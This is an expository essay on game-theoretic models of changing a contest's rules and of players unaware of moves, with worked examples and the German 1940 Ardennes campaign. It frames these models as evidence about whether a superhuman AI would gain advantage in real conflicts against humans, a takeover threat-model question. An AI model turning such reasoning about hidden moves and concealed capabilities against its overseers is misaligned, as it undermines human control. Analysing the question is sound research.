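# Changing the rules of a conflict, and whether it favours a superhuman AI

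## What counts as changing the rules of a contest

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists use it for markets and auctions, and strategists have used it for war and deterrence since the 1950s. Its simplest examples are board games such as chess, where computers have overtaken people. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and later programs kept improving. An AI is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best humans at that task.

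A rule change is a step that alters the players, actions, information, outcomes or payoffs of a contest as the opponent understood it. In a real conflict, a party might introduce a weapon that the other side has never seen, cut a rival off from its banks, or persuade a court that the rival's conduct is a crime. A chess player has no such options. This open-endedness may protect humans from a machine that would easily beat them at chess, but it may also give the machine its greatest advantage.

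### The parts of a modelled game

A modelled game is a contest that someone has written down in full. The economist Rasmusen (2009) lists four parts to the rules of a game: the players, the actions open to each, the information each has, and the payoffs. He defines the outcome as whatever the modeller picks out as interesting once play is over. Counting outcomes as a fifth part is useful because an outcome is distinct from its value to a player. The philosopher Wolff (2010) illustrates this with two prisoners. The rules determine that one goes free while the other serves ten years, and each prisoner then ranks that result against the others.

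In chess the players are White and Black, and the actions are the legal moves in the current position. Both players see the whole board. The outcome is a win, a loss or a draw, and the payoffs are what those results are worth to each player. Someone who needs only a draw to win the tournament has different payoffs from someone who must win the game, even though the legal moves are the same.

Outside board games, a formal description of a contest leaves out most of it. In Rasmusen's example, an entrepreneur, NewCleaner, is deciding whether to open a dry-cleaning store in a town that already has one, OldCleaner. NewCleaner must also choose equipment and hire workers, but the model includes only its choice to enter or stay out and OldCleaner's choice of a low or high price. In a normal economy, if NewCleaner enters and OldCleaner keeps its price high, each firm makes $100,000. If OldCleaner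 starts a price war instead, NewCleaner loses $100,000 and OldCleaner loses $50,000. If NewCleaner stays out and OldCleaner keeps its price high, OldCleaner makes $300,000.

A chess engine faces no such gap between the model and the contest. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given perfect knowledge of the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It used the rules to work out which position follows from a sequence of moves, to detect the end of a game, and to score the result as 1, 0 or -1. In effect it had a flawless simulator, and it played 44 million training games in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72.

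AlphaZero's neural network assigned a probability to each of 4,672 possible moves, and the program set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The list covered every way of moving a piece but did not include actions outside the game, such as bribing the opponent, and more training would not have added them.

A later program, MuZero, is not given the rules. It learns them during self-play and plans with the model it has learned (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021). That is a real step towards handling contests whose rules nobody has written down. But the game it learned stayed the same between rounds, and the program could play as many rounds as its makers would pay for.

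### Surprises, cheating and real changes

A move can be surprising without changing the rules. AlphaZero's style awed the chess world, and *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a widespread feeling that the program had understood things about chess that people had overlooked. Anecdotally, top players have since become more willing to push the h-pawn, which starts at the edge of the board. All of those moves were legal before AlphaZero existed, and anyone could have found them by listing the legal moves, but people had misjudged how good they were.

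Cheating is different from changing the rules. In David Kelley's definition of a game, which Juul cites in *The Game, the Player, the World*, the rules specify an object to attain and the permissible means of attaining it. A chess player who consults an engine on a hidden phone violates the permissible means but still wants a win on the scoresheet, and needs everyone else to go on believing that the rules hold. The line is not perfectly sharp, since the cheat does use an action that the opponent had not counted on. It stays fairly sharp in chess because an arbiter can annul the result. States at war often have no such arbiter, so a breach that succeeds and goes unpunished may become part of how people fight.

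Now suppose that NewCleaner buys a van, collects clothes from customers' doors and cleans them in another town. This is a new action made possible by a new capability, and it breaks no rule. OldCleaner had prepared for a rival with a shop, and could not have predicted the van by studying the original model, because the model did not include that option.

OldCleaner might reply by persuading the town council to license dry cleaners. The council would then decide which firms may compete, although the work of cleaning clothes would stay the same. Or NewCleaner's investors might start to judge the firm by its number of customers rather than its profit, so that losing $100,000 in a price war would no longer count as a defeat. Struggles over what the rules are, who enforces them and who may take part make up a meta-game around the original contest.

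A change in information alone can be enough to change the rules of a contest. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of the secret ballot. The voters, candidates and available votes stay the same, but because secrecy is compulsory, a voter cannot prove how he voted. He therefore has nothing to sell, and anyone who threatens him cannot make the punishment depend on his vote.

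### Schelling's strategic moves

Some rule changes require no new technology or new referee. In what Schelling calls a strategic move, a player restricts his own behaviour to change what the other side expects him to do, and so influences its choice. The clearest case is a commitment, which Schelling describes as the player visibly and irreversibly lowering some of his own payoffs.

One of his examples has two players, Row and Column. Column chooses first, and Row sees the choice before answering. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

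| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks i | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Row picks ii | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Column picks I, Row does best with i, and Column gets 5. If Column picks II, Row does best with ii, and Column gets only 2. So Column picks I, and Row gets 2. Now suppose Row arranges, before play begins, to forfeit 5 if he picks i. His payoffs in the upper row fall to -3 and -4, so ii becomes his better reply to either choice. Column sees that picking I would now bring her 1 and picking II would bring her 2, so she picks II and Row gets 5. Row has gained 3 by lowering some of his own payoffs, and he never incurs the penalty.

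A threat works in the same way, except that it commits the player to a reaction. OldCleaner wants NewCleaner to believe that entering will start a price war. But once NewCleaner has entered, a price war costs OldCleaner $50,000 and a high price earns it $100,000, so the threat is not credible. If OldCleaner had signed a contract under which it would forfeit more than $150,000 for failing to cut its price, the price war would be its better choice. NewCleaner would then lose $100,000 by entering and nothing by staying out, so it would stay out.

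Strategic moves differ from the delivery van because a commitment works only if the opponent learns of it and believes it. Schelling points out that a threat is useless if it never reaches the person it is meant for. By contrast, a new capability often works best while the opponent doesn't know about it.

A theorist's model of a contest can also leave out moves like these. Myerson recalls in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that game theorists of the 1950s mostly studied coalition models, which were mathematically simple but omitted too much of the strategic structure that Schelling needed.

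### Is every rule change only a move in a larger game?

A game theorist may object that none of this changes any rules, because the van, the licence and the forfeit were possible all along. If we include them in the model from the start, they become moves in a larger game, to which ordinary game theory applies.

Much of this objection is right, and Schelling enlarged the game himself. In the example above, Row can commit to i, commit to ii or stay uncommitted, and can combine each of these with any of four plans for answering Column. That makes 12 strategies. Column needs a choice for each of Row's three opening steps, which makes 8 strategies. The table grows from four cells to 96, and Schelling recovers the same solution, with Row committed to ii, by striking out inferior rows and columns in turn. The objection also shows that a rule change is always relative to somebody's description of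 the contest. The van was physically possible before anyone thought of it. The definition therefore refers to the contest as the opponent understood it.

Schelling takes a game with three choices a side and lets each player make commitments beforehand. The enlarged table needs more than a googol of columns (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). A table that large does not by itself make a game hard to analyse, and Schelling adds that this one is not terribly hard to analyse as a sequence of moves. Chess also has far more strategies than anyone could list, but AlphaZero played it without listing them. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, using its neural network to pick the promising ones.

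The serious obstacle is specifying the moves. Schelling says that one can build the larger table "once we have specified what moves are available" and in what order, but a player who has never thought of the van cannot specify it. Game theorists call this unawareness, which is different from thinking the van unlikely. Search does not solve the problem, because a search program needs a way to get the result of each move it tries. AlphaZero used the rules of the game for that and MuZero used repeated play, but nobody can fight the same war repeatedly.

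Leonard Savage, the founder of Bayesian decision theory (a standard account of rational choice under uncertainty), drew a similar line between small and large worlds. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he held that you can always look before you leap in a small world, but that a large world has bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. He thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. Chess played by the rules is a small world despite its enormous number of positions. Scientific discovery belongs to the large worlds, where Savage held that his own theory does not apply, a view Binmore sets out to explain in *Rational Decisions*.

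Adding a row for "something nobody has thought of yet" may give a player good reason to keep some forces or money in reserve, but the player cannot fill in the row's payoffs or calculate a best reply. The larger game is useful only to the extent that someone can write it down, and the player who can write down more of it than the opponent has the advantage.

### What this means for a superhuman AI

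One view is that openness hinders a smarter machine. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* that real life, unlike chess, is chaotic. Over long horizons, with many people interacting, even a far better analyst soon predicts no better than simple rules of thumb. They conclude that superior strategy brings diminishing returns and that humans with their own AI tools can keep up. The opposite view is that openness favours the machine, because the side better at finding moves that nobody has listed gains more than it would in chess, and its opponents cannot guard against moves they have not imagined.

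People have changed the rules on one another many times, and those cases are evidence about whether doing so would favour a superhuman AI. It is hard to separate the part cleverness played from everything else the change required. Four questions help to do that for each kind of rule change.

- Who could see the possibility? If it took a rare insight, a better mind would have counted for a lot. If many people had the idea and lacked the means, it would have counted for less.
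- What did it take to make it work? NewCleaner needs money for the van, a driver, and probably a few bad weeks in which clothes go missing. Thinking harder replaces some of this, but not all.
- Whose cooperation did it need? OldCleaner gets its licensing rule only if the council votes for it. Schelling's arbitrator has authority only because the players surrender it to him, and they must also be able to trust him. At points like these, people can refuse.
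- How long did the opponent take to answer? Schelling imagines one man with six bullets holding up twenty. They can overwhelm him if they accept six deaths. He announces that whoever moves first gets shot first, and now they need a way to move all at once. There the answers come within seconds. An army or a legislature may need years, and the side that changed the rules has the advantage for as long as that takes.

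## Games in which one player knows of moves the other does not

OldCleaner was unaware of its rival's van, which is different from giving the van a probability of zero. A player who gives an event zero probability has considered it and ruled it out, and ordinary game theory can handle that.

*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) offers a test for whether a firm has ruled out a move or never thought of it. Suppose someone tells OldCleaner that a rival might or might not use a van. The remark contains no evidence, so a firm that had considered vans and given them zero probability would carry on as before, but a firm that had never thought of vans may change its plans. The possibility need not be hard to imagine. OldCleaner's manager could have thought of vans with another hour at his desk, but hadn't by the time he had to decide.

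Being unaware of an event can affect behaviour differently from giving it zero probability. People often prefer a short contract to a long one because they can foresee next year better than the next twenty. Dekel and colleagues point out that giving unforeseen events zero probability cannot explain this preference. If the parties gave every distant surprise a probability of zero, they would see no drawback in leaving those surprises out of a long contract, and so no advantage in a short one.

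### Why the standard model of knowledge leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a list of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. A player knows something if it holds in every state she considers possible. Because she has the whole list, she can also tell what she doesn't know. For example, a basketball fan who missed a game knows that he doesn't know who won.

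*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) illustrates unawareness with a man who is having a house built and has never thought about city rules on driveways. He doesn't know that the rules forbid the driveway he wants, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

Some theorists tried to capture this by loosening the standard model so that a player can fail to notice her own ignorance. In an example from the economist John Geanakoplos, a scientist runs a routine experiment. It has never occurred to her that the ozone layer might be disintegrating. If it is, an odd result leads her to discover this. If it isn't, she gets the result she expected and learns nothing, so in the model she still considers both states possible. Dekel and colleagues find this puzzling, since a scientist who considers the loss possible has evidently thought of it.

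They also prove that the standard model cannot contain a player who is unaware of something, in this example or any other. Suppose OldCleaner is unaware of the van. Then it must also be unaware that it is unaware of the van. A player who is unaware of something neither knows it nor knows that it doesn't know it, so OldCleaner does not know that the following sentence is true: "OldCleaner does not know that it is unaware of the van." But the sentence is true in every state, because nobody can know that they are unaware of vans in particular without having vans in mind. In the standard model a player knows whatever is true in every state, so OldCleaner must also know the sentence, which is a contradiction.

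They attribute the problem to the standard model's use of a single list of states as both the analyst's and the player's description of how the world might be. An unaware player should have a less complete description than the analyst.

Not everyone accepts the proof. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects its assumption that a player knows whatever is true in every state, and argues that a revised version leaves room for unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends the standard model for two of them. These objections affect how much of the old mathematics theorists can keep, but they do not support the idea that an unaware player has considered every possibility. Ordinary game theory is unsuitable for inventions because it relies on that idea.

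### A separate game for each point of view

The natural way to model a player who does not know every move is to write down more than one game. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) starts with the real game, drawn as a tree in which each branch is a move. At every point where a player has to choose, it records which parts of the tree that player is aware of and attaches the game she believes she is playing, which may be smaller than the real one.

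A player's game includes her beliefs about the games that other players see, but she cannot believe that an opponent is thinking of a move she has never thought of herself. If OldCleaner is unaware of vans, it also treats NewCleaner as unaware of them. An unaware player therefore underestimates her opponent as well as the number of available moves.

The definition of a strategy also has to change. In an ordinary game, a strategy is a plan for every situation the player might meet, but a player can't plan for a situation she has never imagined. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give her a separate strategy for each game she might at some point take to be the real one. If she becomes aware of a new move, they treat her as a new player who inherits the position and does her best from there.

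A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Halpern and Rêgo require this within each point of view, and they prove that every such game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. They prove it by combining all the games into one large ordinary game, in which OldCleaner before it thought of vans and OldCleaner afterwards count as two different players.

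One example shows how unawareness can hurt both players. Player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass the turn to B. B can then go down, which gives A 2 and B 3, or go across, which gives A 0 and B 2. If A knows about both of B's moves, A passes and B goes down, and both do better than if A had stopped. If A doesn't know that B can go down, A expects to get 0 from passing, so A stops.

Now suppose that both players know every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B does not know he can go down. If A passes, A gets 0 if B is unaware of that move and 2 if B is aware of it, which averages 2(1 − p). Stopping gives A 1, so A stops if p is above one half. Both players then get 1, even though both knew the moves that would have given them more.

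Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, builds on the same idea. He defines a game with unawareness as a collection of standard games that covers how each player sees the game, how she thinks the others see it, and so on. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper use a family of game trees, from bare to detailed, and link each point in a detailed tree to the place in a barer tree where an unaware player believes she is. They reject equilibrium for such games and ask only which strategies a rational player could choose if she expects the others to be rational too.

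Analysts of real conflicts already had a related tool, the hypergame, which the operational researcher Peter Bennett proposed in the 1970s. In a hypergame, each side acts on its own list of players, options and preferences. In the simplest kind, neither side realises that the other is playing a different game; in a richer kind, at least one side does and can exploit the mismatch. Players in a hypergame can be plainly mistaken, as when a general believes in an enemy division that does not exist, whereas players in the Heifetz, Meier and Schipper framework can only be unaware of things. This makes hypergames easier to fit to a messy historical case. The later theories are stricter about what a player can believe about an opponent's beliefs, and about how her picture of the game changes once she has seen a new move.

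### The value of a forest route that only the attacker knows

An invented example shows how much a hidden move can be worth. An attacker can advance along a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Each entry is the attacker's chance of success.

| | Guard North | Guard South |
|---|---|---|
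| Attack North | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Attack South | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the attacker always went north, the defender would always guard the north. Both sides therefore need a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Here each side should toss a fair coin. The attacker then succeeds half the time, and neither side can improve on this by changing its own strategy. This success rate, 0.5, is called the value of the game.

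Suppose the attacker finds a route through the forest, as German armour reached France through the Ardennes in 1940, and the defender has never thought of one. An attack through the forest succeeds with probability 0.7 whichever road the defender guards. The defender keeps tossing its coin, which is still the right strategy for the game it believes it is playing. By going through the forest, the attacker raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7.

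After the attack the defender knows about the forest and can guard it as well, though still only one route at a time.

| | Guard North | Guard South | Guard forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack North | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Attack South | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Attack through forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The defender should now guard each road with probability 0.375 and the forest with probability 0.25. An attack on either road then succeeds with probability 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.575. An attack through the forest succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.575, so no route is better for the attacker. The attacker should use each road with probability 0.3125 and the forest with probability 0.375, which gives it a 0.575 chance of success whatever the defender guards.

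The forest route therefore gains the attacker 0.2 in the first attack, when it is a surprise, and 0.075 in every later attack. The attacker loses the other 0.125 once the defender discovers the route, but keeps the 0.075 because the defender has to spread the same troops over three routes. If the first attack decides the war, only the gain of 0.2 matters. If the two sides fight year after year, the later gains soon add up to more than the first.

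Discovering a move helps the defender only once it can act on what it has learned. Suppose the defender hears about the forest but needs six months to build a post there. Until then it can still guard only the two roads, and the attacker can keep using the forest with a 0.7 chance of success. The attacker keeps its larger gain until the post is ready.

The attacker also has to be confident that the defender is still unaware of the forest. Suppose it gives this a probability p. A defender who does know about the forest, and knows that the attacker is unsure, will exploit this by guarding the forest more often. If p is one half, for instance, an aware defender guards the forest half the time. The attacker therefore expects to meet troops there with probability 0.25, the same as if everyone knew about the route. Its best mixed strategy then gives it 0.575 again, even if the defender turns out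 to be unaware.

The attacker should rely on the forest alone only when p, the probability that the defender does not know about it, is above 0.75. An aware defender would then always guard the forest, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p). This is 0.575 at p = 0.75 and reaches 0.7 only when the attacker is certain that the defender is unaware. An attacker that cannot tell what its opponent knows may therefore gain nothing from surprise. The value of a hidden move depends partly on information about the opponent's thinking, which the attacker does not get by inventing the move.

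### What happens after the move comes out

The 0.7 in the example cannot last, because using the forest reveals it. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, calls games like this "self-destroying" because rational play destroys at least one player's picture of the game. He distinguishes discovery, in which a player adds a possibility she had not conceived of, from learning, in which she rules possibilities out, as when the defender sees tracks and concludes that the enemy has gone north.

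In Schipper's simplest example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. An earlier draft of the paper (Schipper 2018) gives the payoffs. If she does the job herself, she gets 1 and the agent gets 7. She knows of two things the agent might do if she delegates, which would bring her 10 or 5. She has never thought of a third, which would bring her 0 and the agent 10. She delegates because both outcomes she can imagine beat 1. The agent then takes the third action because 10 is the most he can get.

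Each of them played rationally, and every theory of such games that Schipper considers predicts this result. He argues that it still isn't an equilibrium in any useful sense. Economists usually think of an equilibrium as a pattern people settle into after playing many times, but the employer will not delegate again. She now knows about the third action, so she does the job herself and gets 1.

Schipper models this as a discovery process. After each round, every player adds whatever she has just seen to her picture of the game before they play again. He proves that discovery always ends, because the real game has a finite number of moves and players never forget one they have discovered. Eventually their play reveals nothing new, and Schipper calls the game at that point "self-confirming". He also shows that from any starting point there is a process that reaches such a game and a stable pattern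 of play, with players always choosing strategies they could defend by reasoning about each other's rationality.

Play can be stable even when some players are unaware of some moves. In another of Schipper's examples, player 1 knows of a good follow-up move that becomes available only if player 2 first chooses a certain action. Player 2 is unaware of the follow-up, and without it the action looks poor, so he never takes it and never finds out. The follow-up would have led to the best outcome for both. Player 1 would like to tell him about it, but the game has no way for her to communicate. Two sides can thus settle into a long rivalry that they understand differently, and repetition will not correct their misunderstandings.

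Sometimes a player gains by deliberately revealing a hidden move. Schipper describes two people who want to meet but prefer different places. Player 1 can also stay away for a payoff of 2, but player 2 doesn't know this. They play twice. Player 1 stays away in the first round to show player 2 that he can, then turns up in the second. Player 2 reasons that player 1 would not have given up a guaranteed 2 unless he expected more, which he can get only at his favourite place, so she goes there too. Like Schelling's commitments, the option to stay away influences the opponent only once she knows about it.

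The convergence result depends on assumptions that few real conflicts meet. It assumes that the full set of moves is fixed at the start and that the same players return to the same underlying game, so a defender who loses the war to the first surprise still plays the second round. It also assumes that each player sees her own payoff at the end of a round and understands what a newly discovered move would bring her. Schipper himself notes that Röntgen did not realise at once that the X-rays he had discovered were harmful. The result also does not indicate how many rounds convergence will take.

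Schipper also assumes that players maximise their payoff in the current round without planning ahead, which excludes the important choice of whether to save a secret weapon for later. Suppose the attacker in the forest example faces a minor battle now, worth 1, and a major one later, worth 10. If it uses the forest at once, its expected result is 0.7 × 1 + 0.575 × 10 = 6.45. If it fights the minor battle on the roads and saves the forest, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.5. Saving the forest is better if the chance that the defender discovers it in the meantime is below 84 per cent. A player with a valuable hidden move may therefore look ordinary for a long time, and an opponent who judges it by the battles so far will underestimate it.

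### Suspecting a move that one cannot name

So far, the unaware player has not suspected that she is missing anything. Real commanders usually do, because they have read about past surprises. They expect that the enemy may have something they haven't thought of, even if they can't say what.

Halpern and Rêgo represent an unknown move with a "virtual move". The player adds a branch to her own game tree for something the opponent might do, and attaches her best guess about how she would fare afterwards. They compare this to a chess program, which searches a certain number of moves ahead and then gives the position a rough score instead of playing it out. The player's guess has less evidence behind it than the program's score, however. A chess program's designers can test its scores against millions of finished games, whereas a general has very few past surprises to go on, and the next one may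 resemble none of them.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø approach the same problem through the theory of individual choice. Their decision-maker can expect to discover something she cannot yet describe. She assigns a probability to making such a discovery and a value, good or bad, to whatever it may turn out to be. Karni and Vierø have also proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising her beliefs after the discovery. Under this rule, the probabilities of the old possibilities shrink in proportion to make room for the new one, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating rules out some possibilities and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

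Suppose the defender gives an attack from the north a probability of 0.6 and an attack from the south 0.4. It then discovers the forest route and gives it a probability of 0.25. The rule leaves 0.45 for the north and 0.30 for the south, so the north is still one and a half times as likely as the south. The rule does not determine the 0.25. Keeping the old ratio can also be a mistake. If the forest path branches off the northern road, the troops that scouts saw heading north may have been on their way to the forest.

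A defender who suspects an unknown route can prepare for it by keeping a reserve. Suppose the reserve has to come from the troops on the roads, so that an attack on a guarded road succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. The attacker's chance of success in the two-road game then rises from 0.5 to 0.55. But the reserve can rush to any unexpected place, which lowers the chance of success by an unforeseen route from 0.7 to 0.5. An attacker that knows about the forest now does better on the roads, so its chance of success is 0.55 whether or not a hidden route exists. Without the reserve, that chance would be 0.5 if there is no hidden route and 0.7 if there is, so the reserve is worth keeping if the defender thinks the probability of a hidden route is above one in four.

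In this example the defender neutralises the forest route without discovering it. The 0.5 is hard to estimate, because the defender has to judge how well its reserve would cope with an attack it can't describe. A general-purpose reserve protects against surprises of roughly the kind its owner had in mind, but infantry that could block a forest path may be useless against an attack from the air.

Diversifying works in a similar way. An army that spreads its fuel over five depots probably can't lose all of it to a single surprise, whatever form the surprise takes, as it could if it kept the fuel in one depot. But it needs more guards and longer supply lines. Watching the opponent also helps, because the defender can discover the unknown move sooner. In the forest example, early discovery cuts the attacker's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.575 if the defender still has time to move a guard.

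A player who suspects there are moves they don't know of can respond in other ways. Halpern and Rêgo note that a player may delay a decision in the hope of becoming aware of more moves, and that a country may become readier to make peace if it suspects its enemy has an unknown technology. Dekel and colleagues observe that people who write constitutions deliberately leave them vague so that their successors can adapt them to unforeseen circumstances.

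A player can also risk a lower payoff to find out whether the other has moves he doesn't know of. Schipper sketches a game in which both players want the same outcome. One of them can end it at once for a payoff of 4, or continue with an action that, as far as he can see, yields 3. If he trusts his own view of the game, he ends it. If he suspects that his partner has a good move he hasn't thought of, he may continue to see what happens. This works best between partners, because probing an enemy may lose him much more than the 1 he risks here.

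### The modeller has to know the move already

In 1972 the economist George Shackle complained that game theory had eliminated surprise, which he called "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". Schipper quotes the complaint and sets out to answer it. He and the other theorists of unawareness succeed in part, because players in their models can be surprised, can learn that they misunderstood the contest, and can exploit an opponent who does not yet know what they know.

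Halpern and Rêgo describe the full game as the view of an "omniscient" modeller, who knows every player and every possible move. Schipper's players discover actions during play, but those actions were in the modeller's tree from the start. Someone had to write a row for the forest route before anyone could calculate its value. Nobody can write all the rows in a rich domain, where there are too many strategies to search and no known mechanics to rule outcomes out.

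The theory therefore describes the effects of an invention but not how anyone comes to invent it. An analyst can use it to calculate what a hidden move is worth, how much of that value survives discovery, and what a reserve would save. If the attacker were a superhuman AI, the tables would give the same figures, 0.7 and 0.575. They don't show whether the AI would have found the forest route before a human staff did, or how many other routes it might have found.

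## How armies invent new ways of fighting

The route in the forest example comes from the German invasion of France in May 1940, when tanks came through the Ardennes, a range of wooded hills where France, Belgium and Luxembourg meet. France surrendered six weeks later. The attacker in the example simply had the route, but Germany had spent twenty years building an army that could use it. The French also knew the forest well, whereas the defender in the example had never thought of the route.

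### From the First World War to the panzer division

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and left it without tanks or an air force. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army, set up 57 committees to study the war. He asked them for short reports on situations nobody had foreseen, how well the army's old ideas had coped, the use of new weapons, and problems that were still unsolved. Murray's *Two Lectures* (2002) names only one other major effort to study that war's lessons, by the American General Pershing's headquarters. Murray thinks most armies barely study their last war, despite the common complaint that they prepare for it.

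The Germans also tested their ideas. In 1922 they held an exercise in the Harz mountains to see how far mobility could make up for small numbers. Seeckt approved of the exercise and told all staffs to study the report, but he wrote that much about the tactical use of motor vehicles was still unclear. Citino (1999), in *The Path to Blitzkrieg*, follows the reform through the army's autumn manoeuvres. In his account, officers such as Seeckt, Wilhelm Groener and Oswald Lutz laid the groundwork before Hitler took power in 1933.

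Tanks made it harder for a general to keep control because they could outrun messengers and telephone lines. The Germans relied on radio instead. *Radio to Free Europe* (Clark, 1998) describes how they distributed sets down to the lowest practical level. They also held an exercise devoted to radio.

The panzer division came from this work. Citino (2011), in *The War Hitler Won*, describes it as a formation built around tanks, with infantry, artillery, scouts, supply columns and bridging equipment that could all move as fast as the tanks. Tanks need engineers to cross a river with no bridge, and infantry and artillery to deal with hidden guns. A panzer division had these with it, so it did not have to wait for slower units to catch up.

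### Through the Ardennes

Germany first planned to make its main attack through Belgium. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying a draft of the plan crashed there, and the Allies captured the draft. *Germans invade the Low Countries*, a page on a history website, gives this as one reason for the change of plan and Hitler's liking for a gamble as another. General Erich von Manstein proposed sending the main force through the Ardennes forest, and the tank commander Heinz Guderian backed him. A few weeks before the invasion, Guderian used a war game to practise crossing the river Meuse, on the far side of the forest.

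The invasion began on 10 May. An attack in the north drew many of the best British and French troops into Belgium and the Netherlands. Meanwhile the tanks drove through the forest, began crossing the Meuse on 13 May and reached the English Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

French commanders had considered an attack through the Ardennes and posted troops along the Meuse, but they expected an attacker to need well over a week to bring up enough artillery to cross the river. The Germans crossed on the fourth day, using dive-bombers in place of much of the artillery. They then headed for the coast before most of their infantry had caught up, and the French could not form a new line in time. French commanders had not imagined that an army could keep moving so fast after leaving the forest.

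### Fewer tanks and more radios

Germany won with fewer tanks than its opponents. *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser, 2013), first published in German in 1995, is the best-known study of the campaign. The table compares the book's count of Allied tanks, as reproduced by the history blog Chris Intel Corner (2013), with the usual estimate for Germany.

| Army | Tanks in May 1940 |
|---|---|
| France, north-eastern front | 3,254 |
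| Britain | 640, with 330 of them still on the way |
| Belgium | about 270 |
| Netherlands | 40 armoured vehicles |
| Allied total | 4,204 |
| Germany | about 2,400 |

Many of the German tanks were also poorly armed. The Panzer I had only two machine guns and the Panzer II had a 20 mm gun, while many Allied tanks carried guns of 37 mm or more.

The Germans were far better at passing on information and acting on it. According to HistoryNet's review of *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2006), they had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators as the French. German units typically acted on an order within minutes, whereas the French rarely acted in less than two or three days. When General Maxime Weygand took over the French army mid-campaign, his headquarters had one telephone, and its operator went to lunch from noon until two.

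German commanders also needed fewer orders, because a superior set the goal and left the method to the officer on the spot, a tradition that went back at least to the 1800s. French orders could be hard to carry out even when they arrived in time. *The war in the West, 1939–1940* (2015), a chapter in a Cambridge history, describes the order to the general responsible for the counter-attack at Sedan, where Guderian had crossed the Meuse. The order required the French general to spread his force along a defensive line and also attack as soon as possible, but he could not use the same tanks for both.

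### Nobody had planned a blitzkrieg

People usually call this way of fighting blitzkrieg, or lightning war. The common account that Germany invented it between the wars as a doctrine (an armed force's shared account of how it will fight) is "largely fictitious", according to Citino. Soldiers of several countries used the word in the 1930s for any quick victory, and *Time* and *Life* magazines made it popular. The German army hardly used it without quotation marks.

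Citino argues that the German army stood out because it was trying to revive an old way of fighting. Prussia was a poor state with stronger neighbours, and since the 17th century its rulers had tried to fight short wars in which large units moved quickly to surround the enemy. German officers saw tanks and aircraft as a way to do this again after trench warfare had made it impossible.

Decisions made during the war are also evidence that Germany had not planned a blitzkrieg. In December 1939 Hitler ordered industry to triple its output of ammunition within six months, but not to build more tanks. The historian Adam Tooze, interviewed in *Germany's new form of war*, takes this to mean that Hitler still expected a war of attrition like the First World War. Frieser calls the 1940 plan a gamble by a country with no strategy for defeating Britain and France. HistoryNet's reviewer adds that a merely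 decent Allied performance should have stopped it.

The same reviewer fairly objects that the campaign Frieser describes, which was fast, relied on surprise and committed everything from the start, sounds rather like blitzkrieg. The disagreement is partly about the word "blitzkrieg". The Germans did have a practised way of fighting with tanks and radio, but they had no theory that it would defeat France in six weeks. They succeeded through long preparation and a great deal of luck, and historians cannot rerun the campaign to find out how much each contributed.

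### Where new ways of fighting come from

Political scientists have used the armies of this period to argue about what makes an armed force change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen argues that the main cause is the balance of power. In his account, armed forces prefer their routines, but when a rival grows stronger, worried politicians force them to change, often with help from an unconventional officer.

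Stephen Rosen gives senior officers the central role in military innovation. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* quotes his view that peacetime innovators need "a new theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like. Haelig's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* explains that they must also change how the service trains and promotes people, so that young officers who practise the new method can rise to command. This is slow because the young officers need years to become generals.

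Murray, who studied the period with Allan Millett, gives most weight to education and honest experiment. He borrows the historian Michael Howard's comparison of a peacetime army to a surgeon who cannot operate for twenty or thirty years and can prepare for his return only with books and rubber dummies. An army's exercises are useful only if they can show its leaders where they are wrong.

In 2006 Adam Grissom objected that researchers had concentrated on generals and politicians and knew far less about changes that begin in fighting units. For example, German crews in the Spanish Civil War found that their 88 mm anti-aircraft gun could destroy tanks. The army dismissed that use in a 1937 review, but crews used the gun against tanks again in France and North Africa, where it became famous.

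German armour supports part of Posen's theory. Germany was weaker than its neighbours in the 1920s, which gave its officers a strong reason to look for an advantage in mobility. But Seeckt's committees met more than a decade before Hitler began to support Guderian, so Hitler mostly funded an idea that soldiers had already developed. Rosen's theory fits the 1930s better. Guderian and a minority of like-minded officers faced resistance inside the army, and the new panzer divisions gave them commands of their own.

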